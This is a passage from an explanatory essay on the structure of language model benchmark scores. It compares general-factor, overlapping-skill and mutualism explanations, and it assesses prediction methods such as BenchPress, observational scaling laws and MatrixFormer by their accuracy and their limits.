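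Correlations are higher when benchmarks share more skills. With four skills, each used by a different three of the four benchmarks, every correlation is 2/3 and the first component accounts for 75% of the variance, even though no skill is used by all four benchmarks.

Thomson made the same point against Spearman's main statistical argument. Spearman had shown that a general factor produces a "hierarchy", a table of correlations in which the entries in any two columns keep a constant ratio. In *A Hierarchy Without a General Factor* (1916), Thomson constructed a table for ten tests that had no general factor but came very close to this pattern. Its correlations differed by an average of 0.016 from those in the table he compared it with, and he noted that random error would be larger than this unless the sample had more than 1,000 cases. A close fit to a one-factor model is therefore compatible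 with both Thomson's explanation and Spearman's.

The high correlations between language model benchmarks limit what kind of sampling could explain them. If each benchmark uses a random share q of a very large pool of equally important skills, the expected correlation between two benchmarks is also q. Correlations of about 0.7 would therefore require every benchmark to use about 70% of the pool. If the aim is only to predict scores, proponents of a general factor could fairly call the total of these skills a general ability. But the skills are independent, so training could improve some of them and leave the rest unchanged.

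### Abilities that help one another

In the mutualism model, which van der Maas and colleagues proposed in 2006, abilities start out independent, but growth in one promotes growth in the others. For example, learning to read makes it easier to learn mathematics, and knowing mathematics may help with reading technical texts.

In a simple version with two abilities, x₁ and x₂ are their final levels, K₁ and K₂ are the levels they would reach alone, and m is how much each benefits from the other:

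x₁ = K₁ + m × x₂,

x₂ = K₂ + m × x₁.

Solving these equations gives x₁ = (K₁ + m × K₂) / (1 − m²) and x₂ = (K₂ + m × K₁) / (1 − m²), so each final level depends on both starting potentials. If K₁ and K₂ are independent and have equal variance, the correlation between the final abilities is 2m / (1 + m²). This is 0.55 when m = 0.3 and 0.80 when m = 0.5.

*A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence* (Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn, 2009) discusses Thomson's model and mutualism as alternatives to Spearman's theory that don't require a general factor. Krakauer distinguishes a general factor as a statistical regularity from a general factor as a cause. Thomson's model and mutualism are compatible with the statistical regularity but not with a general factor that causes it.

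Mutualism could apply to language models, because one network learns all its skills together and practice at programming might improve its reasoning on other tasks. Direct evidence is mixed. When Hu and colleagues trained a small model on Sokoban, some of its other skills improved, but others stayed the same or got worse.

The case for a shared cause is stronger for language models than for people, because we know that larger models trained on more data do better at many tasks. But a shared cause does not imply a shared ability, since more computation could produce or strengthen many separate skills.

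### Rating tasks instead of extracting factors

The ADeLe Team, which develops a method for measuring AI abilities, argues that factor analysis is unsuitable for language models because the factors depend on which models and benchmarks a researcher includes. If every model in a sample is equally good at understanding simple instructions, that ability can't appear as a factor, even if every benchmark requires it. The same is true of an ability that every model lacks. Models and benchmarks change every few months, whereas human populations change slowly and psychologists have spent decades assembling diverse tests. The team blames changes in the models and benchmarks studied for much of the disagreement over how many factors there are.

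In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues instead defined the abilities in advance and rated how much of each a question demands. They used 18 scales, including logical reasoning, understanding other minds and knowledge of natural science, each running from 0, for no demand, to 5 or more. GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks using written instructions for every level. On a sample of questions, its ratings had an average rank correlation of 0.86 with the consensus of five people.

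To estimate a model's knowledge of natural science, for example, the researchers follow these steps:

1. Keep the questions on which no other demand is higher than the demand for natural science.
2. Calculate the share of correct answers at each level of that demand.
3. Fit an S-shaped curve to these shares.
4. Find the level at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success.

For Llama-3.1-405B, that level was 4.3. The model answered 62% of the selected questions correctly, but this percentage would fall below 40% if somebody added many copies of the hardest ones. The estimate of 4.3 would stay the same and, unlike a factor score, doesn't depend on the results of any other model.

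Two of the scales measure features that can distort a benchmark score. Atypicality is how unlikely a question is to have appeared online or in textbooks, which helps to identify possible contamination. Volume is how long the task would take a competent person. It can affect scores because a question with ten easy sums is harder to get right than a question with one.

The demand ratings can also predict which new questions a model will get right. For each of 15 models, the researchers trained a predictor on the ratings and tested it on tasks it hadn't seen. The AUC ranged from 0.73 to 0.85.

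None of this rules out a general factor. Zhou and colleagues found mostly low or moderate correlations between the scales, but those correlations describe how often the demands occur together in questions, not how the abilities vary together across models. A model that is strong on one scale could still be strong on all 18. The scales also reflect the researchers' choices, and the ADeLe Team accepts that other sets of abilities could work if they predicted well.

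Language models can perform unevenly even if there is a strong general factor. The team, however, considers such uneven performance inconsistent with the claim that models have only one to three abilities.

### Four explanations for the same correlations

Each pair of the four benchmarks in the skills example had a correlation of 1/3. The table below lists four explanations that could account for exactly those correlations, and what each predicts if a developer successfully trains a model on one narrow skill.

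| Explanation | What produces correlations of 1/3 | Effect of training one skill |
|---|---|---|
| One general ability | Every benchmark has a loading of 0.58 on it | One benchmark improves, unless the training also raises general ability |
| Size | Size explains a third of the variation in each of four otherwise unrelated abilities | One benchmark improves |
| Overlapping skills | Every pair of benchmarks shares one of three skills | Two benchmarks improve |
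| Mutualism | Each ability adds about 12% of its level to each of the others | All four improve, the trained one most |

Testing more models would make the correlations more precise, but they would still be 1/3 under every explanation, so they couldn't show which one is right. Data on model size can show how much size matters, but not whether it affects scores through one ability or many. A training experiment is more informative. Training on Sokoban improved performance on some tasks but not others, which looks most like overlapping skills, although a single small model is weak evidence. The result could also be consistent with a general ability, because practising one game need not raise it, just as coaching a student for one exam need not make the student better at everything.

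Comparing different ways of improving models gives a better test of a single general ability. If larger size and training in step-by-step reasoning both worked only by raising that ability, both should raise scores across the benchmarks in the same proportions. Zhou and colleagues found instead that size mainly determined how much the models knew, while models trained to reason at length gained most in logic, mathematics, abstraction and understanding other minds. The study covered only 15 models from three families, so the exact pattern is uncertain, but it is hard to explain with one ability.

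## Predicting scores from a few shared dimensions

Researchers can predict benchmark scores without knowing why the scores correlate. The regressions in the game study need a separate formula for each target benchmark, fitted to models with scores on both the target and the predictors. Researchers can instead learn a few shared dimensions from all the models and benchmarks at once. A new model's known scores determine its position on these dimensions, and that position gives a prediction for every benchmark where its score is missing. This works fairly well for filling gaps in a table of existing models, but is much less reliable for ranking close competitors or predicting the scores of models stronger than any in the table.

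### From a capability space to forecasts

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) developed this approach for language models in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*. They summarised models' scores on standard benchmarks with three principal components, the first of which explained about 80% of the variation. They then fitted S-shaped curves to predict a model's score on a harder task, such as working as an agent, from its values on these components.

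Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, used a similar idea to forecast future models. Their method has two steps:

capability = c × release date + d,

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−(e × capability + f))).

They tested it on 38 existing models and six benchmarks, always fitting to earlier models and predicting later ones. For the best models of each period, the typical error (the square root of the average squared error) was 8.2 percentage points when the first principal component measured capability, 9.5 points when Chatbot Arena ratings did, and 12.5 points when they predicted scores directly from the release date. They used the ratings for their actual forecasts because nearly all leading models had a rating.

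Pimpale and colleagues forecast scores for January 2026 on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real software bugs. They predicted 54% for models running in a simple agent program and 87% for the best publicly known setup. Anthropic reported 77.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, using only a command line and a file editor, and 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 that November. The forecast for the simple program was therefore more than 20 points too low, and the one for the best setup was probably a few points too high. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that progress might be faster than they forecast, because their data came mostly from models that did not reason at length.

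### How BenchPress fills the table

The method of Ruan and colleagues needs a fixed set of benchmarks that almost every model has taken. BenchPress can use any known scores to predict any missing ones. Zeng and Papailiopoulos built it for their table of 84 models and 133 benchmarks, in which only 23.3% of the cells have scores. It works in four steps:

1. Apply the logit transform to percentage scores, and leave other scales, such as ratings, unchanged.
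2. Rescale each benchmark to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 across the models that have taken it.
3. Fit an offset for each model, an offset for each benchmark and a correction based on two dimensions.
4. Reverse the first two steps to turn the predictions back into ordinary scores.

In the third step, the prediction for model m on benchmark b is

overall average + model offset + benchmark offset + uₘ₁vᵦ₁ + uₘ₂vᵦ₂.

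The model offset is the difference between the model's average rescaled score and the overall average, and the benchmark offset is the same for a benchmark. The u's are the model's positions on the two dimensions, and the v's are the benchmark's loadings on them. BenchPress chooses the u's and v's to minimise

sum over known scores of (actual − predicted)² + 0.1 × (sum of all u² + sum of all v²).

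The second term is a ridge penalty, which keeps a model with few scores from getting an extreme position. The formula multiplies unknown u's by unknown v's, so ordinary regression can't find both at once, and BenchPress uses alternating least squares instead. It starts with random values, fits the u's by ridge regression with the v's fixed, then fits the v's with the u's fixed, and repeats. It averages the results from ten random starts.

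The rescaling in step 2 gives every benchmark an average of zero, so the overall average and the benchmark offsets are also zero. A prediction is therefore the model's average level plus the correction.

In an invented example with one dimension instead of two, we have a new model's scores on three benchmarks and have already estimated the loadings from other models' scores.

| Benchmark | Rescaled score | Difference from the model's average | Loading |
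|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 1.2 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Knowledge | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Mathematics | 0.3 | −0.5 | −1.0 |

The model's average is 0.8. Ridge regression puts its position at

(0.4 × 1.0 + 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1.0) / (1.0² + 0.2² + 1.0² + 0.1) = 0.43.

Suppose the target is a web-search benchmark with a loading of −0.8. The correction is 0.43 × (−0.8) = −0.34, so the predicted rescaled score is 0.46. If the benchmark's average is 60% and its standard deviation is 1 on the logit scale, this converts to a score of 70%, compared with 77% without the correction. The correction is negative because the model does better at coding than at mathematics, and models with that pattern tend to do worse on this target than expected from their average.

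### Why two dimensions predict best

Each added dimension means more numbers to estimate. For a table of 84 models and 133 benchmarks, one dimension requires 216 independent numbers, two require 430 and three require 642. With 2,604 known scores, there are about six scores per number for two dimensions and four for three. Some benchmarks have scores from as few as eight models, and even fewer once the researchers hide some for testing. A third dimension may be real and still make predictions worse if estimating it adds more error than information.

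Zeng and Papailiopoulos found the best number of dimensions by hiding scores and predicting them with a simpler low-rank method, Soft-Impute. Two dimensions gave the lowest error for both raw scores and logits. The researchers then repeated the test on the newest 17 models, removing all of them from the fit and adding back part of one model's scores at a time, so that the method could not copy the scores of a closely related new model. Two dimensions were still best for logits, but one, two and three did about equally well for raw scores.

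In parts of the table with no gaps, two components explained between 91% and 98% of the variation. This is weaker evidence because these parts are small. The part with the most benchmarks has 13 but covers only six models, whose scores can differ in at most five independent directions.

The first dimension is close to a measure of general capability. All 133 benchmarks load on it with the same sign, and the models' ranking on it has a correlation of 0.89 with their average rescaled scores. The second dimension separates coding and long documents from web search and competition mathematics. A higher position on it doesn't indicate a stronger model, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranks above the much newer GPT-5.5.

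Zeng and Papailiopoulos describe a model's scores as largely determined by two numbers, but BenchPress uses three for each model, an offset and a position on each of two dimensions. They chose two dimensions using a method without model offsets, and did not report a separate test of how many dimensions the final method needs. The best number of dimensions also depends on the amount of data.

### How accurate the predictions are

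The main results come from hiding half of each model's known scores, the same test used earlier to compare ranks with other transforms.

| Method | Median error in points |
|---|---|
| Average score on each benchmark | 10.0 |
| Each model's average level, without the logit transform | 8.2 |
| Ruan and colleagues' method, using the eight best-covered benchmarks | 5.9 |
| GPT-5.5, with model and benchmark names hidden | 4.7 |
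| Separate regressions for each target | 4.6 |
| BenchPress | 4.6 |
| GPT-5.5, with names visible | 3.5 |

BenchPress predicts scores clearly better than a model's average level does, unlike the fitted weights in the game study. But using shared dimensions is hardly more accurate than using separate regressions. Its main advantage is that it predicts every missing score, whereas the regressions could predict only 84% of the hidden ones. The regressions need at least five models with scores on both benchmarks, so they probably leave out some of the hardest cases.

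GPT-5.5 received the new model's known scores and those of five similar models. It was more accurate than BenchPress when the names were visible, perhaps because it had memorized published results or the models' reputations. It was about as accurate as BenchPress when the names were hidden.

The comparison with Ruan and colleagues' method is not entirely fair, because that method needs a nearly complete set of benchmarks. When Zeng and Papailiopoulos filled in the whole table before applying the method, the error rose to 12.2 points.

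The method also works on other data. On a table from HELM, its median error was 2.9 points, compared with 4.1 for predicting each benchmark's median score. On a table from Every Eval Ever, a public collection of evaluation results, the errors were 2.9 and 7.0. On an August 2026 update of the original table, with 129 models and 253 benchmarks, the method's median error was 4.4 points.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos searched for the five benchmarks that best predict the rest, and chose GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam, Codeforces, MMLU-Pro and ARC-AGI-1. The median error with these five was 3.93 points. A cheaper set, which replaces three of them with Aider Polyglot, MATH-500 and AIME 2026, had a median error of 4.55 points. The errors would probably be larger for a new model, because they chose each set using the same scores they used to measure its error.

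The median error of 3.93 also counts each model's five known scores as predictions with zero error. If every model had taken all five benchmarks, these would make up 420 of the 2,604 scores, or 16%. The figure of 3.93 would then be the 40th percentile of the errors on the scores BenchPress had to predict, and the median of those errors would be higher.

The test on newly released models also has the problem of counting known scores as zero errors. For each of 27 models released between DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.1, the researchers fitted BenchPress only to earlier models, then revealed a few of the new model's scores. The median error was 9.20 points with one known score, 4.83 with five and 2.57 with ten. For a model with 30 scores in total, the reported median would be the 40th percentile of the real prediction errors with five known scores, and the 25th with ten. Part of the apparent improvement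 between five and ten therefore comes from including more zeros in the median.

### What the five-point margin hides

For someone choosing between models, the order can matter more than the exact scores. BenchPress correctly ordered 92.1% of model pairs whose true scores on a benchmark differed by at least five points.

| Smallest true gap included | Pairs | Correct order |
|---|---|---|
| Any gap above zero | 589,830 | 83.8% |
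| 1 point | 561,283 | 86.3% |
| 2 points | 531,498 | 88.0% |
| 5 points | 454,090 | 92.1% |

The five-point margin leaves out 135,740 pairs, or 23% of the total. By a rough estimate from the table, BenchPress ordered 56% of these correctly, only slightly better than chance. It ordered about 494,000 pairs correctly overall, and about 418,000 of those had a gap of at least five points, which leaves about 76,000 correct among the close pairs. The estimate is rough because the published percentages are medians across benchmarks, not shares of all pairs.

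A user also can't apply the margin in advance, because it depends on the true gap, which is unknown until somebody runs the benchmark. A model predicted to lead by six points may actually lead by one.

The best models often have similar scores, so predicted rankings are less useful at the top. When Zeng and Papailiopoulos used BenchPress to fill in the hidden scores on each benchmark, the predicted top tenth typically contained 72.4% of the models in the true top tenth. For the top 30%, the figure was 83.9%. Many of the scores in these rankings were real, so a ranking made entirely of predictions would probably be less accurate.

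### When to trust a prediction

The size of the error varies about 40-fold between models. Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested 16 possible reasons and found strong evidence for eight:

- Benchmarks are easier to predict when more models have taken them, when another benchmark correlates closely with them, and when models' scores are less spread out.
- Models are easier to predict when they have more known scores, when another model has a similar pattern of scores, when the table includes recently released models, when they score highly, and when they are reasoning models.

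In a test on 43 benchmarks, removing all the other benchmarks in the target's category had no detectable effect on the prediction error, but removing those whose correlation with the target was at least 0.85 increased it. Correlations between benchmarks are therefore more useful for prediction than labels such as "mathematics" and "coding".

Those correlations are reliable only when enough models have scores on both benchmarks. GDPval, a test of professional tasks, correlates at 0.99 with the web-search benchmark WideSearch, but only five models have scores on both. Zeng and Papailiopoulos attribute the high correlation to how few and how similar these models are, and caution against concluding that the tests measure the same thing.

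They also trained a second predictor to estimate the error of each prediction, using the amount of relevant data and the disagreement between several prediction methods. The median error was 1.83 points for the 20% of predictions with the lowest estimated errors, 2.51 for the lowest 40%, and about 4.6 for all of them. The second predictor can also give a range designed to contain the true score 90% of the time.

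A prediction with a small expected error may still not be useful for ranking models. Scores are easier to predict on benchmarks where models score similarly, but a small error on these benchmarks can reverse the models' order. Estimating the chance that one model beats another would be more useful for ranking.

BenchPress also predicts the score that a developer or leaderboard would probably report. This may differ from the result of a controlled test, because developers may report favourable results.

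### One factor in the structure, several in the predictions

Zhu's table gives a score for each of 96 model configurations on each of 12 benchmarks, and one organisation ran all the tests. Zhu uses the label "economic" for the four benchmarks that simulate paid work or tool use: GDPval, Terminal-Bench v2.1 (work at a command line), and τ²-Bench and τ³-Banking (customer service using tools).

Zhu fixed four hypotheses in advance, one of them in two parts.

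| Hypothesis | Required result | Actual result | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One factor dominates | More than 50% of shared variation | 74.5% | Yes |
| The first factor follows release date | R-squared of at least 0.30 | 0.505 | Yes |
| Adjusting for date weakens that factor | Share falls by at least 15 points | 14.9 points | No |
| Economic benchmarks form their own factor | Parallel analysis keeps such a factor | Only one factor kept | No |
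| Several factors predict economic benchmarks better than one index | Interval for the improvement is above zero, and most targets improve | 0.037 (0.019 to 0.055) | Yes |

The third result narrowly missed its threshold, but its 95% interval, from a rise of 5.3 points to a fall of 32.7, is too wide to tell whether date accounts for much of the first factor.

The last two results are compatible because a dimension can improve predictions slightly even when it is too weak to stand out from noise in the correlations. Only one factor passed the structural test, parallel analysis. The second had an eigenvalue of 0.91 and needed one above 1.57. The prediction test required only a consistent reduction in error, and using several factors cut the typical error on the economic benchmarks from 0.474 to 0.433 standard deviations, or about 9%.

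The improvement doesn't show that economic benchmarks measure a separate ability. Three factors also predicted the eight other benchmarks better than the average did, by a mean of 0.048. The predictors for each economic benchmark also included the other three economic benchmarks, and Zhu did not test whether the non-economic benchmarks alone could predict all four.

The analysis used three factors, although none of the usual rules selected that number. The improvement was 0.021 with two factors, 0.058 with four and 0.059 with five, so it did not depend on using exactly three. This supports the idea that the best number of dimensions depends on the data, because weak dimensions are easier to estimate from a complete table than from one with three-quarters of its scores missing.

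The choice of prediction method mattered much more, because the extra factors helped only linear methods. With these methods, predictions improved for all four economic benchmarks, although the interval for τ²-Bench included zero. With the two tree-based methods, predictions got worse for all four, and the average squared error rose by 0.23 and 0.18, several times the reduction with ridge regression.

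Zhu notes that the tree methods were less accurate even with a single index, and got worse with three inputs and only 96 configurations. The reversal is therefore more likely to reflect the tree methods' need for more data than a lack of further dimensions. But the plan did not specify a prediction method, so the evidence is weaker than the interval suggests. The plan's timing is also hard to verify. Files on Zhu's own system show that it existed 59 minutes before the data were downloaded, but the public deposit came later.

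The choice of baseline also matters. The first of the three factors alone had an R-squared of only 0.11, compared with 0.77 for the plain average that Zhu used, so testing several factors against that one factor would have shown a very large but misleading improvement.

### Newer ways to complete the table

Two methods from late 2026 try to improve on low-rank completion. The first is MatrixFormer, a neural network trained on more than a million artificial tables with missing entries. *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model* compares it with the method that Smola used, which predicts unknown scores directly from the correlations between benchmarks:

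predicted scores = Rᵤₖ(Rₖₖ + 0.01I)⁻¹zₖ.

Here zₖ contains the model's known scores, Rₖₖ the correlations among the benchmarks with known scores, and Rᵤₖ the correlations between those benchmarks and the ones with unknown scores. With one known benchmark, the prediction is the model's rescaled score on it times its correlation with the target, divided by 1.01.

The table gives the typical error, in standard deviations, after revealing scores on up to 15 well-chosen benchmarks.

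| Data | Models | Benchmarks | Share filled | MatrixFormer | Correlation method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores collected for BenchPress | 83 | 49 | 34% | 0.907 | 1.179 |
| Nine collections combined | 118 | 114 | 31% | 0.608 | 0.717 |
| MTEB (tests of text-embedding models) | 263 | 56 | 77% | 0.405 | 0.401 |
| MMLU subjects | 5,452 | 57 | 100% | 0.290 | 0.271 |

MatrixFormer did better on the two tables with many gaps, where correlations are hard to estimate. With plenty of data, the simpler correlation method was as good or slightly better. The first row uses an earlier version of the BenchPress data but does not test the BenchPress method, so we can't use it to compare the accuracy of MatrixFormer and BenchPress. An error of 0.907 standard deviations is large, and on this table the correlation method did little better than predicting each benchmark's average.

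*Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (Helm, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) uses the text of models' saved answers as well as their scores. The method represents questions and answers as lists of numbers and places two models close together if they answer similar questions in similar ways, so the models don't need to have answered the same questions. It then predicts a model's missing score from the five nearest models that have one.

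With only ten models from HELM, low-rank completion alone had an average error of 13.9 points, and combining it with these predictions lowered the error to 12.0. Each prediction excluded all other models from the same developer. With all 93 HELM models, the error fell from 10.5 to 10.0, which was not a significant difference across tasks. The gain was larger on 45 models from Every Eval Ever, where the error fell from 9.6 to 6.9 points and every task improved. Saved answers therefore seem most useful when there are few models to learn from, although the Every Eval Ever result shows that they can also help in larger samples.

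### Models stronger than any seen before

Predictions are least reliable for a new model that is better than all earlier ones, which is also where they would be most valuable. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025) studied this problem in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*. They ran a new model on a small sample of one benchmark's questions and used earlier models' answers to estimate its score on the full benchmark, which is a different task from filling a score matrix.

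In a comparison of 11 prediction methods on 19 benchmarks, the methods worked best when the new model resembled the earlier ones, and became much less accurate when it scored higher than all of them. For these higher-scoring models, no existing method consistently beat averaging the results on a random sample of questions. A new method introduced in the same study did, but its advantage was modest.

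BenchPress can't use that simple average because the new model hasn't answered any of the target benchmark's questions, so its prediction depends entirely on relationships learned from other models. Suppose every earlier model scored between 1% and 3% on a hard benchmark with 100 questions. On the logit scale, the step from 1% to 3% is about as large as the step from 50% to 75%, but it is only two more correct answers, which could be luck. Those scores would be almost no help in predicting how quickly a stronger model's results will rise.

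Zeng and Papailiopoulos found some direct evidence that prediction accuracy depends on which models BenchPress is fitted to. They predicted the newest third of their models from three known scores each, and the errors were smaller when they fitted BenchPress to the middle third than when they fitted it to the oldest. Their test on 27 new releases is more encouraging, but it doesn't isolate the hardest case, a model stronger than every earlier one, because the new releases did not have to be that strong. They also found that high-scoring models were easier to predict than low-scoring ones. Extrapolation could still be a problem, because the table already contained other strong models for comparison.

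Zeng and Papailiopoulos consider Ruan and colleagues' scaling curves more suitable than BenchPress for predicting a much stronger model's scores from those of weaker models alone. The curves at least describe how scores change as capability rises, though a forecast from them still assumes that the same curve holds beyond the data.
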